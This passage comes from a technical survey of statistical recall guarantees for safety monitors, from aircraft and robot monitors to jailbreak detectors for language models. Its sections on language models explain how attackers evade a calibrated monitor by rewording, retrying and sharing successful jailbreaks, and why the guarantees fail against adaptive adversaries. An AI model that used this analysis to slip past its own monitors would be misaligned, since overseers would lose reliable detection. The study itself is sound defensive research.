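A monitor's outcomes are harder to learn. If an alarm makes the aircraft stop, nobody finds out whether it would have left the runway. If the monitor misses a failure, the engineers may learn of it only after the aircraft has left the runway. If they record only those misses, the level falls below zero after six of them. Without recorded catches it never recovers, so the alarm stays on.

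The opposite bias is more dangerous. A company that reviews only the chatbot conversations its monitor flags will record catches but no misses, so its records will show perfect recall. After 1,000 recorded catches, the level rises from 5% to 55%, and the monitor will miss more than half of the failures like those it was calibrated on.

### Collision warnings for simulated cars

Lin and colleagues get labels without waiting for crashes. Their monitor predicts a car's path over the next five time steps and calculates its safety margin, which is its distance from obstacles minus the minimum allowed. The alarm sounds if the predicted margin is smaller than an allowance for error. Five steps later, the monitor measures the actual margin and adjusts the allowance using Gibbs and Candès's rule. Every step produces a label, whether or not the car comes close to hitting anything.

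The tests used a small car that drove through corridors with a laser range sensor, and a race car in traffic. The changed conditions were fewer sensor rays, added sensor noise, or more vehicles. The table shows recall followed by precision, the share of alarms that were correct.

| Condition | Ordinary calibration | Adaptive calibration | Adaptive calibration with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor car, familiar conditions | 66%, 68% | 90%, 56% | Not applicable |
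| Corridor car, five sensor rays missing | 56%, 85% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Corridor car, strong sensor noise | 90%, 79% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles | 90%, 67% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

With five rays missing, adaptive calibration kept its guarantee but caught only 56% of safety violations, no more than ordinary calibration did. The guarantee limits how often, on average over all time steps, the monitor overestimates the safety margin by more than the allowance. A car in a straight corridor is easy to predict, but the path predictor made its worst errors at the corners, where the car is most likely to hit a wall. The average error rate can therefore be on target while the monitor misses many safety violations.

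Recall rose to 94% only after Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the path predictor on badly predicted cases from the new conditions. The theorem doesn't ensure this improvement, which came from better predictions. They also assumed that the monitor knew the map and the positions of the car and all obstacles without error, even when the car's own sensor was faulty. A real monitor that relied on the same faulty sensor would get worse labels.

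### Buying labels at random

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method for systems that never learn whether their own predictions were right. For each new case, the program either outputs a set of possible labels or asks an expert for the true label, but never both. It chooses at random when to ask, and does so on a share $T^{-1/3}$ of $T$ cases, which is about 5% for the streams in the paper's safety test.

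When the program gets a label, it calculates how every candidate threshold would have done on that case. A threshold gets a reward if its set contains the true label, and tighter thresholds get larger rewards. Since the queries are random, the program can scale up these results to estimate each threshold's total reward over all cases. It then chooses thresholds at random, strongly favouring those with the highest estimates.

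If $M$ is the set of candidate thresholds and $\beta$ is a coverage setting chosen by the engineer, expected coverage is at least

$$\beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln |M|}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

The bound holds for any stream of cases fixed in advance. It does not cover attackers who adapt to the program's choices, which is a problem for monitors of language models.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts labelled as safe or as belonging to one of 13 risk categories. They trained a classifier on ordinary prompts, then tested it on 6,404 prompts rewritten to disguise what they were requesting. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% on ordinary prompts to 59.1% on the rewritten ones. With $\beta$ at 0.75 and eight candidate thresholds, the method covered 77.6% of the rewritten prompts, with an average of 5.75 labels per set. With 64 thresholds, it covered 72.1%, with an average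 of 2.99 labels per set. These coverage figures count every query as an error. The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the difference was modest given that it saw the true label of every prompt, about 20 times as many labels.

Measured coverage stayed above the theoretical bound, but the bound is loose. With 6,404 prompts and 32 thresholds, it subtracts about 25 percentage points, so even the highest setting guarantees only about 75% coverage. At that setting, nothing in the program keeps its sets small. A 95% guarantee would require more than 800,000 prompts.

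This coverage also differs from recall because it averages over safe and harmful prompts. If half of the prompts were safe and the program covered all of those, 75% overall coverage would mean covering only half of the harmful ones. A version for recall would have to learn from failures alone, and random queries find few of them. If one case in 1,000 is a failure and the program queries 5% of cases at random, it gets an average of one labelled failure for every 20,000 cases.

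Querying also works better for some systems than others. A person can judge whether a prompt is harmful by reading it, but a pilot who takes over from TaxiNet changes what the aircraft does next, so nobody learns whether TaxiNet would have steered it off the runway.

### Detecting the change

A less ambitious plan is to keep the original bound and watch for signs that it no longer applies. When a test detects a shift, the system can switch to its fallback while engineers collect new failures and recalibrate, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for TaxiNet with a simulator.

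*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of detection on a simulated taxiing aircraft. A neural network tries to tell new data from old. If nothing has changed, it can only guess, so it is right half the time. The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by about 1.46 after each correct answer and by about 0.54 after each wrong one, and raises an alert when the score reaches 100. Without a shift, the average multiplier is 1, so the probability that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

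The test needs no labels, and it needs at least 13 correct answers to raise an alert. In the 2024 experiment, it detected a noisy camera after an average of 15 samples and a new airport after 22, compared with 38 and 63 for an older method. Hindy and colleagues tested the camera images and the system's outputs separately, because a failing camera and a new airport need different repairs. Their theory treats each complete taxi run as one sample, so a delay of 15 samples could mean 15 runs with a threshold that no longer has a guarantee.

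Leong's 2026 study measured how many prompts passed between a shift and the resulting alert for the four prompt classifiers. Its test compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a set of reference scores, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Each of 800 simulated streams began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 that were mostly harmful. In 86.8% of them, the test raised an alert only after the switch and raised none on a matching stream with no switch. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Averaged over both window sizes, it ranged from 24 to 94 prompts, depending on the classifier and the kind of shift.

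Ordinary variation can also set off such a test. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing and computer code, the shift test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the test on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%.

More importantly, scores can change without a drop in recall. In Leong's streams, even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed greatly after the switch, because the prompts had become harmful. On the runways, a sensitive test for such changes would probably have raised an alert at both KSFO and KEWR, although recall was above its target at KSFO and below it at KEWR.

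Recall can also fall sharply while the scores barely change. Suppose 1% of cases are failures and the monitor's recall falls from 95% to 45% because half of the failures now look safe. Only 0.5% of all scores have changed, which is far too few to notice in a window of 100. Leong saw a related problem in a small test. When a classifier wrongly scored harmful prompts as safe, its scores still looked normal and usually caused no alert.

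*WATCH* (2025) combines detection with reweighting to adapt to mild shifts in the inputs and raise an alert for severe ones. A second test, on the inputs alone, helps engineers distinguish an extreme change in the inputs from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Without outcome data, though, no test can detect a worn tyre that leaves the camera images unchanged.

The table lists what each repair assumes and what it can then guarantee.

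| Repair | Added assumption | Information needed from the new conditions | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted calibration (Tibshirani and colleagues) | Only the mix of inputs changes, the old conditions could produce every kind of new input, and the weights are correct. | Unlabelled inputs | Average recall in the new conditions |
| Robust calibration (Zhao and colleagues) | The scores of failures change by no more than a known cap, which for total variation distance must be smaller than the target miss rate. | None, if engineers can justify the cap some other way | Average recall under any change within the cap |
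| Adaptive calibration on failures (Gibbs and Candès) | Engineers learn of every failure, whether the monitor caught it or missed it. | The outcome of each failure | The long-run average miss rate, but not the rate just after a change |
| Calibration with random queries (Skalse and colleagues) | An expert gives correct labels, and the stream of cases does not react to the program. | Labels for a small random share of cases | Expected coverage over all cases, which is not recall |
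| Shift detection followed by recalibration (Hindy and colleagues, Leong) | The harmful change shows up in the data being tested, and the fallback is safe until engineers have collected new failures. | Unlabelled inputs or scores, then new failures | False alerts only, in the test by Hindy and colleagues, with no recall bound until recalibration |

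## Whether calibration data can represent attackers of language models

People who want forbidden help from a chatbot react to a monitor, unlike runways, towels and bottles. If the monitor stops one conversation, they can reword the request and try again, and they can share any wording that works. The three views of recall bounds differ first on whether a developer can make calibration failures exchangeable with later ones when people choose their inputs to get past the monitor.

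### One threshold for a whole sequence

Schirmer and colleagues count a whole conversation or chain of reasoning as one calibration example, as other researchers do with robot runs. Since their monitor checks one threshold $\lambda$ at every step and raises an alarm at the first score below it, only the lowest score matters:

$$\text{miss} \iff \min_t s_t \ge \lambda.$$

If the five steps of a wrong solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, the calibration set records only the lowest score, 0.3. The rank argument then applies to these lowest scores, regardless of how long the solutions are or how their steps depend on one another. With 19 wrong solutions and a 5% target, the threshold has to be just above the highest of the 19 recorded scores.

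*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrates on single fields in the requests that an AI agent sends to other programs, rather than on whole sequences. One episode contributes many fields, so the guarantee requires the fields themselves to be exchangeable. That assumption is harder to justify when an attacker can influence several fields in the same episode.

Checking every step also gives safe sequences more chances to cause a false alarm. If each step of a safe conversation independently had a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold, a 20-step conversation would set off the alarm 18% of the time.

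In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues tested a bound on missed detections with MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A third model compared the final answers with the answer key, and a fourth scored each step of the reasoning. The miss rate stayed within its target for both models, but strict targets caused many false alarms, especially with Claude.

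The researchers link Claude's higher false alarm rate to its larger share of correct solutions. That share can't be the whole explanation, because the false alarm rate is calculated only on correct solutions. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot, and a model that is wrong 10% of the time also supplies fewer failures for calibration.

Nobody was trying to fool the monitor in this experiment. Schirmer and colleagues did have conversations in which red teamers, people who attack a model to test it, tried to get harmful answers, but they used them only to test control of false alarms. The monitor's recall on those conversations levelled off below 80%, so a 95% recall target would probably have required more false alarms than any limit they tried would allow.

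They compared their monitor with e-valuator, which uses a sequential test like Hindy and colleagues' test for shifts. As scores arrive, e-valuator updates a ratio: how likely the scores so far would be for an unsafe output, divided by how likely they would be for a safe one. If the ratio is exact, the test bounds false alarms for a sequence of any length. It does not bound misses, because an unsafe output whose scores look safe may never raise the ratio.

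### Conf-Guard

Schirmer and colleagues' definition counts an alarm as a catch even if it sounds after the chatbot has given a harmful answer. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) count only alarms raised before a harmful answer reaches the user. Their system checks each response before the user sees it and ends the conversation if the score is at or below the threshold. (It is unrelated to Arunkumar and colleagues' ConfGuard for maintenance agents.)

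Each calibration example is a malicious conversation with a label $\tau_*$, the last turn before the first jailbroken response. If $\tau$ is the last turn that the user gets to see, the theorem states that

$$P(\tau \le \tau_*) \ge \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the chosen level, such as 95%. The proof uses conformal risk control, but the rank argument gives the same result. The monitor stops a conversation in time if its lowest score, up to and including the first jailbroken response, is at or below the threshold. The engineer can therefore rank these lowest scores as before. Another version of Conf-Guard reads only the user's prompts and has to stop before the model answers the first malicious one.

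The theorem covers all malicious conversations, including those in which the model refuses to help. A conversation with no jailbroken response counts as a success for the monitor, whatever it does. In one of the test datasets, the model gave a jailbroken response in only about half of the malicious conversations. A 95% guarantee there would let 5% of all attacks succeed, which is about 10% of the attacks that the model would not have resisted, so recall (the share of true failures caught) could be as low as 90%. A developer who wants 95% recall has to calibrate only on attacks that succeed without the monitor.

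Zhang and colleagues generated most of their data by having one language model attack another, using 13 strategies across 10 topics. Two further datasets used attack prompts written by human red teamers. On each of the six datasets, they tested six existing classifiers on responses and seven on prompts, and they report no violations of the guarantee in any of the 78 combinations. On one dataset, the guarantee also held with calibration sets of only 15 to 60 conversations.

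The test is good evidence that the method works as intended, but the calibration and test attacks came from the same sources. The attacking model was given the conversation so far but no feedback from the monitor, so it could not learn to avoid the alarm. The test sets were small, with 86 to 208 malicious conversations each. With 89 conversations, a measured recall of 91% would not be surprising even if the monitor's 95% bound were valid.

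The labels have errors too. Three people checked a tenth of the malicious conversations in three datasets and agreed with the machine's labels on 95.5% of turns. The 4.5% disagreement matters when the target is to let through at most 5% of attacks.

Human-written attacks seemed harder to catch than model-written ones. When Zhang and colleagues set thresholds to stop 5% of benign conversations, their selected monitor missed 12.5% of the attacks in one model-written dataset and 3.4% in another, but 47.2% of the human-written attacks. People also wrote the benign conversations in the human-written dataset, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a threshold calibrated on model-written attacks could have much lower recall on human-written ones.

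### Three strategies left out of calibration

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating on 10 of the 13 attack strategies and testing on the other three. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in others, such as with a classifier that takes only prompts as input.

That failure fits one argument for why new attacks may be less of a problem than they seem. Attackers can word a request however they like, but the attack succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer, so a monitor that reads answers may recognise an attack even when it has never seen the strategy. One example is weak support for this argument, though, and the researchers do not say that every failure involved prompts alone.

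The score that Zhang and colleagues added to the existing classifiers might also help with new strategies. It measures how far each turn is from the five most similar turns in a collection of benign conversations, so it doesn't require examples of attacks. If either of two calibrated monitors can end the conversation, the guarantee still holds, because a second monitor can only add alarms. If both must raise an alarm to end it, each needs a 97.5% guarantee for the pair to have a 95% guarantee.

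The test was fairly easy. It used a single dataset and 13 attack strategies that were already public, and the same model wrote both the calibration attacks and the unseen ones. Zhang and colleagues list new jailbreak techniques as a main limitation, since these can make later attacks differ from the calibration set. They suggest reweighting as future work, but it can't help with a technique that has no counterpart among the calibration attacks.

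### Hiring attackers at random

Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than people often think, because it has to hold between conversations, not between turns. Suppose a developer picks an attacker at random from a finite pool and asks her to do her best to jailbreak the model. Repeating this procedure produces exchangeable conversations, even if the attackers change their approach after every reply. The researchers call this realistic because a developer could hire randomly selected red teams.

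This is correct for the next attacker whom the developer hires in the same way. After release, however, the developer no longer chooses who attacks. Suppose the monitor catches 98% of attacks by ordinary testers and 68% of attacks by experts, and that experts make up a tenth of the hired pool. Recall is then

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.68 = 0.95.$$

If half of the attackers after release are experts, recall falls to 83%, even though nobody has invented anything new.

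How the developer samples the pool also matters. Ten red teams that write 40 conversations each produce 400 calibration examples, but conversations from the same team are likely to resemble one another, and a conversation from an eleventh team is not exchangeable with them. The developer could keep one random conversation from each team, but with ten examples the lowest possible target miss rate is 1/11, or 9.1%. Arunkumar and colleagues had the same problem with overlapping windows from one engine and solved it by counting engines instead of windows.

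Timing is a deeper problem that better hiring can't fix. The engineer computes the threshold from the calibration attacks, so the people who wrote them could not have been reacting to it, but later attackers can. Even if the same people attack before and after release, swapping an early conversation with a late one would change the joint distribution, so exchangeability fails. The developer can collect attacks on the deployed monitor and recalibrate, but the next attackers can then probe the new threshold.

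Attackers can adapt simply by retrying and sharing what works. If a monitor misses 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting past it at least once. If that person shares the successful conversation, and copies of it make up a fifth of later attacks, recall drops from 95% to 76%.

Tests of a commercial system show a similar cycle. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In every round, often within hours, the testers found "universal" cybersecurity jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Real attackers would probably take longer, because the testers had advantages such as access to the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback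 from its classifiers.

More elaborate versions of conformal prediction don't remove the difficulty. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied language models that see messages from other agents. Pressure from those agents cut coverage for a targeted group of questions from 87% to 47%, while average coverage could still look healthy. The paper considers several other conformal methods and concludes that none restores exchangeability "under an adaptive adversary". Its experiments concern guarantees for sets of possible answers, not for alarms, but both kinds of guarantee assume exchangeability.

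Attackers are less of a threat to bounds on false alarms, because ordinary users have no reason to try to trigger the monitor. *ConformalGuard* (2026) bounds the share of legitimate events that a classifier flags, but does not guarantee recall. It notes that attackers who disguise harmful inputs change the detection rate but not this false alarm rate. The false alarm bound still depends on the source of the data. One classifier with a 1% target, calibrated on legitimate emails from one collection, flagged 2.1% of those from another.

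A different kind of guarantee limits the damage an undetected attack can do. Arunkumar and colleagues show that any attack their maintenance monitor misses can shift the predicted engine life by at most a known amount. This holds even if future attacks don't resemble past ones. It works because the harm is an error in a number, which the monitor can check against physical limits, whereas the harm in a chatbot's answer has no comparable scale.

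### How laboratories report recall

OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, describe their misuse filters in system cards or model cards. These documents report how the filters performed in tests but don't prove a lower limit on recall.

The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 gives the most detail. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model checks those conversations and blocks high-risk responses. On OpenAI's evaluation set, the whole system had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The set mixes borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real use, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples.

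Such a set can reveal weaknesses, but it isn't a random sample of attacks. OpenAI made it deliberately difficult, so recall could be higher on typical misuse, though it could be lower against people who study the monitor. OpenAI doesn't give a confidence interval or the number of examples, so a recall of 94.8% could mean 91 catches out of 96 or 948 out of 1,000. If the examples were independent draws from one source, the 95% confidence lower bound on recall would be about 89% for the smaller sample and about 93.5% for the larger one.

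xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has no recall figure for its filter, only the statement that it refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Direct requests are also the easiest kind to recognise.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) does give confidence intervals for the model's own refusals, measured without the monitor. Attacking models wrote the test prompts to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refused 10.3% of the most severe biology prompts (95% interval: 7.4% to 13.5%), while GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% (96.8% to 99.5%).

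OpenAI warns that the older model's figure does not represent ordinary use, because the prompts targeted models like it. Attackers who adapt to a new model can make an earlier measurement useless in the same way. The narrow interval around 98.2% accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for attackers who now target Astra. OpenAI tested for this by having an attacker it had not used in training write half of the prompts. It also ran adaptive attackers over several turns and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt.

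Outside tests can give quite different figures. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio uses a test called BioTIER, which its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes as a mix of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. According to OpenAI's September card, the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 66.2% isn't directly comparable with the monitor's 94.8% for biology, since the prompts and the definitions of failure differ. To interpret a recall bound, we would likewise need to know whose failures it covers.

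The table puts the main figures together.

| Source | What the test measured | Result | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Recall of the GPT-5.6 misuse monitor, biology | 94.8% | None |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Recall of the GPT-5.6 misuse monitor, cybersecurity | 80.6% | None |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Early recall of the safeguards on red teamers' key prompts for novel biological threats | 93.5% | None |
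| OpenAI, September 2026 | Astra's own refusals of severe adversarial biology prompts | 98.2% | 95% interval of 96.8% to 99.5% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Refusals by Astra with safeguards in SecureBio's test | 82.9% | None |
| xAI, April 2026 | Direct requests refused by Grok 4.20's input filter | "Almost all" | None |

Laboratories also change their safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores change from day to day and gives this as a reason to test often. A recall bound would also need frequent rechecking. If a laboratory retrains the classifier that produces the detector's scores, the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold, even if attackers behave as before.

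Calibrating on real misuse instead of attacks by hired testers would be difficult because confirmed cases are rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic, the maker of Claude, searched this unfiltered traffic. A model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors may behave better than the public, but a developer who needs at least 19 real failures for a 5% target could search a great many conversations without finding them.

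### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would calibrate a monitor on attacks from before a certain date, keep the threshold fixed, and measure recall on later attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) comes closest. It trained a classifier on the first month of its data and tracked the classifier's scores on later prompts. It found that a fixed classifier eventually becomes ineffective because jailbreaks change, and it proposed regularly retraining the classifier on its own confident predictions. This supports the cautious view that calibration data may not represent later attackers. But the study did not set a threshold with a recall bound, so it doesn't show how soon such a bound would fail.

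Researchers could use Conf-Guard's method to make the missing measurement, calibrating on earlier attacks and testing on later ones. With 416 calibration attacks and 208 later ones, the sizes of its larger datasets, chance alone would typically shift measured recall by about 2 percentage points. If the target were 95%, a result below about 91% would be hard to explain by chance. A useful first step would be to calibrate on the model-written attacks in Zhang and colleagues' existing data and test on the human-written ones.

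Having both old and new attacks is not enough, because people may have written the new ones for other systems. The later attackers need to face the monitor itself, see when it ends a conversation, and have time to try again. Researchers also need to find successful attacks without relying on the monitor's alarms. A company that reviews only flagged conversations, for example, would have no record of the attacks its monitor missed. Paid testers can report every attempt, successful or not. A random review of real traffic would include genuine attackers, but it would find very few.

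If recall stayed near its target for months under these conditions, hiring attackers at random would be good enough in practice, even though the theorem would not strictly apply. If recall declined slowly, regular recalibration would make sense, and the rate of decline would show how often it was needed. If recall collapsed within hours or days, as the UK institute's results suggest it might for cybersecurity, a developer could not collect and label enough new attacks in time to recalibrate.

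## What a valid recall bound leaves out: false alarms, subgroups and clustered misses

If new failures are exchangeable with the calibration failures, the recall bound is valid, but it limits only the average miss rate over all failures. A monitor can satisfy it while flagging nearly every safe case, missing half of the failures of one kind, or missing many failures on the same day.

### A useless score with a valid bound

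In 2023, Luo and colleagues showed that the bound can hold even when the score is pure noise. In their grasping trials, they replaced a quarter, then half, then all of the network's score with random noise. The miss rate stayed within the bound every time, but the false alarm rate rose as they added noise. The original score had a false alarm rate of 11% at a 5% target miss rate, compared with 90% to 95% for pure noise, depending on the target.

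These last figures are to be expected, because a random score is as likely to cross the threshold for a good grip as for a bad one. The false alarm rate therefore equals the recall, and a monitor using such a score has to flag 95% of all grips to catch 95% of failures.

### How far the scores separate

A better score lowers the false alarm rate, but there is a limit. Write $P_1$ for the distribution of scores among failures and $P_0$ for the distribution among safe cases. Recall is the probability of an alarm under $P_1$, and the false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm under $P_0$. An alarm is a single event, so by the definition of total variation distance,

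$$\text{recall} - \text{false alarm rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_0).$$

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the same classical limit as a cap of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$ on balanced accuracy. The limit also holds when TV is taken between the distributions of inputs instead of scores, and it then applies to every monitor that reads those inputs, however capable.

In Kim and colleagues' spill experiment, the camera-only monitor's recall was only 4 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate with an empty bottle. With the touch sensor, the difference was 46 points. Recording more spills for calibration would not have helped the camera-only monitor much, because a full opaque bottle looks like an empty one.

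The inequality gives only a minimum for the false alarm rate, and a strict recall target can push the actual rate well above it. The table illustrates this, assuming the scores of failures and safe cases follow two bell curves of equal width. The first column is the distance between the two curves' averages, in standard deviations.

| Distance between averages | Total variation distance | False alarm rate at 95% recall | At 99% recall | At 99.5% recall |
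|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 74.1% | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 36.1% | 62.8% | 71.8% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 8.8% | 25.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.9% | 4.7% | 7.7% |

In the third row, raising recall from 95% to 99.5% almost quadruples the false alarm rate.

### When failures are rare

Even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one case in 10,000 is a failure and that the monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. Out of a million cases, 100 are failures, and the monitor catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 cases are safe, and the monitor flags 9,999 of those. The share of alarms that are real is

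$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} = 0.94\%.$$

If the monitor checks one case per second, it raises about 36 false alarms an hour, while a real failure occurs about once every three hours. Perfect recall would hardly help, since only 100 of 10,099 alarms, or 1%, would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

An alarm raises the probability of a failure from 0.01% to 0.94%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.0005%. But whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on how common failures are, which neither recall nor the false alarm rate measures.

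Test data can therefore mislead people about a monitor. If half of the cases were unsafe, roughly as in Luo and colleagues' nuScenes trials, 99% of alarms would be real at the same recall and false alarm rate.

### Targets that only a trivial rule can meet

A recall bound limits $P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{failure})$, but engineers sometimes limit $P(\text{failure} \mid \text{no alarm})$ instead, the share of failures among the cases that the monitor lets through. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, June 2026) studies such targets for language models that answer questions or extract facts from text. A rule releases only outputs with high enough scores, and the average error of the released outputs must stay at or below a target $\alpha$.

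Kotte proved a minimum for how much any such rule must withhold. Let $\mu$ be the average error before filtering, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $p$ be the share of outputs that the rule releases. The released outputs contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the average error and the withheld ones at most $1-p$. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, which rearranges to

$$1-p \;\ge\; \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

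On the task of finding names in news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24%. To meet a 10% error target, any valid rule has to withhold at least 15.6% of the model's outputs. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an average error of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%.

Reaching the minimum requires a score that ranks the outputs perfectly. If the score is uninformative, the released outputs are as bad on average as the withheld ones, and the only valid rule withholds everything. In Kotte's tests, real scores were often too weak for strict targets, and the best of three methods certified a threshold for only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

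If a target limits the share of all cases that are missed failures, a monitor that never raises an alarm can meet it whenever failures are rarer than the target. With one failure per 10,000 cases, such a monitor meets a 1% target with zero recall. If the target instead limits the share of failures that are missed, a monitor can meet it by flagging every case.

### Recall within subgroups

A monitor with 95% recall may catch every common failure and only half of a rare kind that makes up a tenth of the total:

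$$0.9 \times 1.00 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.95.$$

In this example, nothing has changed since calibration. The calibration set contained the rare failures in the right proportion, and the threshold rule still allowed the monitor to miss half of them. In general, if a group makes up a share $\delta$ of all failures, an overall miss rate of $\alpha$ allows a miss rate of up to $\alpha/\delta$ within the group. With a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor can miss every failure in a group that makes up 5% of all failures.

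In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Both men and women could object to calling 5% the probability of error. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but wrong for every patient under 25.

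### The limits of guarantees for single inputs

An engineer could try to protect every group at once by requiring 95% recall at each individual camera image $x$:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid Y=1,\; X=x) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this kind of validity without assumptions about the data distribution. A monitor with such a guarantee would have to raise an alarm with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every image, including the safe ones. The exception is an input with a positive probability of recurring exactly, such as one of a machine's five settings, because engineers can calibrate on repeated observations of it.

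The reason resembles the earlier argument about two worlds with the same calibration data, but here new cases come from the same process as the calibration set in both worlds. A safe image can have a neighbourhood of very similar images so small that a new image falls inside it with a probability of one in a million. A calibration set of 1,000 images then has at most a 0.1% chance of including any of them. Suppose a second world differs only in that every image in the neighbourhood leads to a failure, so the guarantee requires an alarm there at least 95% of the time. Because the calibration set almost never includes an image that distinguishes the two worlds, the monitor must also raise the alarm at least 94.9% of the time in the first world, where those images are safe. Shrinking the neighbourhood removes the 0.1-point gap, and the same argument works around almost any image.

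Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved the corresponding result for numerical predictions. If a monitor predicted a range for how far the aircraft would end up from the centreline, the range would have to be infinitely long almost everywhere to be valid at every image.

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. They proved, again for numerical ranges, that this is essentially no easier than requiring 99.5% coverage across the whole population.

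For a monitor with a fixed threshold, we can see why by building a subgroup out of its misses. If the monitor misses 2% of all failures, those misses and another 8% that it catches form a tenth of all failures, with a recall of 80%. To have 95% recall in every possible tenth, the monitor can miss at most 0.5% of failures overall. By the rank rule, that limit requires at least 199 calibration failures instead of 19. In the third row of the table above, meeting the limit raises the false alarm rate from 8.8% to 33.6%.

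These results rule out guarantees that hold without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several attempts to relax the requirement, including one by Zhang and Candès that gets an approximate guarantee by assuming the scores follow a mixture distribution.

### Calibrating by named group

Engineers can get a bound for each group if they name the groups in advance and calibrate a separate threshold on each group's failures. The rank argument then applies within each group. Luo and colleagues suggest a driver-warning system with 95% recall whether or not it is raining, but leave it to future work because the method would have to work with few failures.

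A 5% target requires at least 19 failures per group, so two weather groups need at least 38. A runway monitor with a separate group for each combination of three runways, day or night, and clear or cloudy skies has 12 groups and needs at least 228. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) notes that a class with too few examples gets no usable threshold. A monitor would therefore always raise the alarm for a group with too few failures.

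Failures usually don't divide evenly among groups, so a team has to record more of them than an even split would require. If the rarest group makes up 1% of failures, a team has to record about 1,900 to expect 19 from that group.

Small groups also make each group's threshold less reliable. With 19 independent failures in each of 12 groups, each threshold has a 13.5% chance of giving a recall below 90%. The chance that recall is below 90% in at least one group is $1 - 0.865^{12}$, or about 82%, even though each group's average guarantee holds.

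A monitor can switch between thresholds only if it has data that identify each case's group. It can look up the weather, but it may have no measurement of tyre wear. When the group can't be identified, engineers can calibrate a threshold on each kind of failure and use the lowest one for every case. Each kind keeps its bound, because lowering the threshold can only add alarms. However, the false alarm rate for all cases then depends on the threshold needed for the kind that is hardest to detect.

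Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues apply the most cautious threshold among the groups that contain the new case. This works well if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. They measure its complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every subset. For example, a team might want a guarantee for every group of similar images, with similarity measured by the distance between pixel values. For images with 40,000 pixels, the VC dimension is 40,001. The lower bound from Barber and colleagues implies that with fewer than about 20,000 calibration examples, the guarantee is no better than the trivial one.

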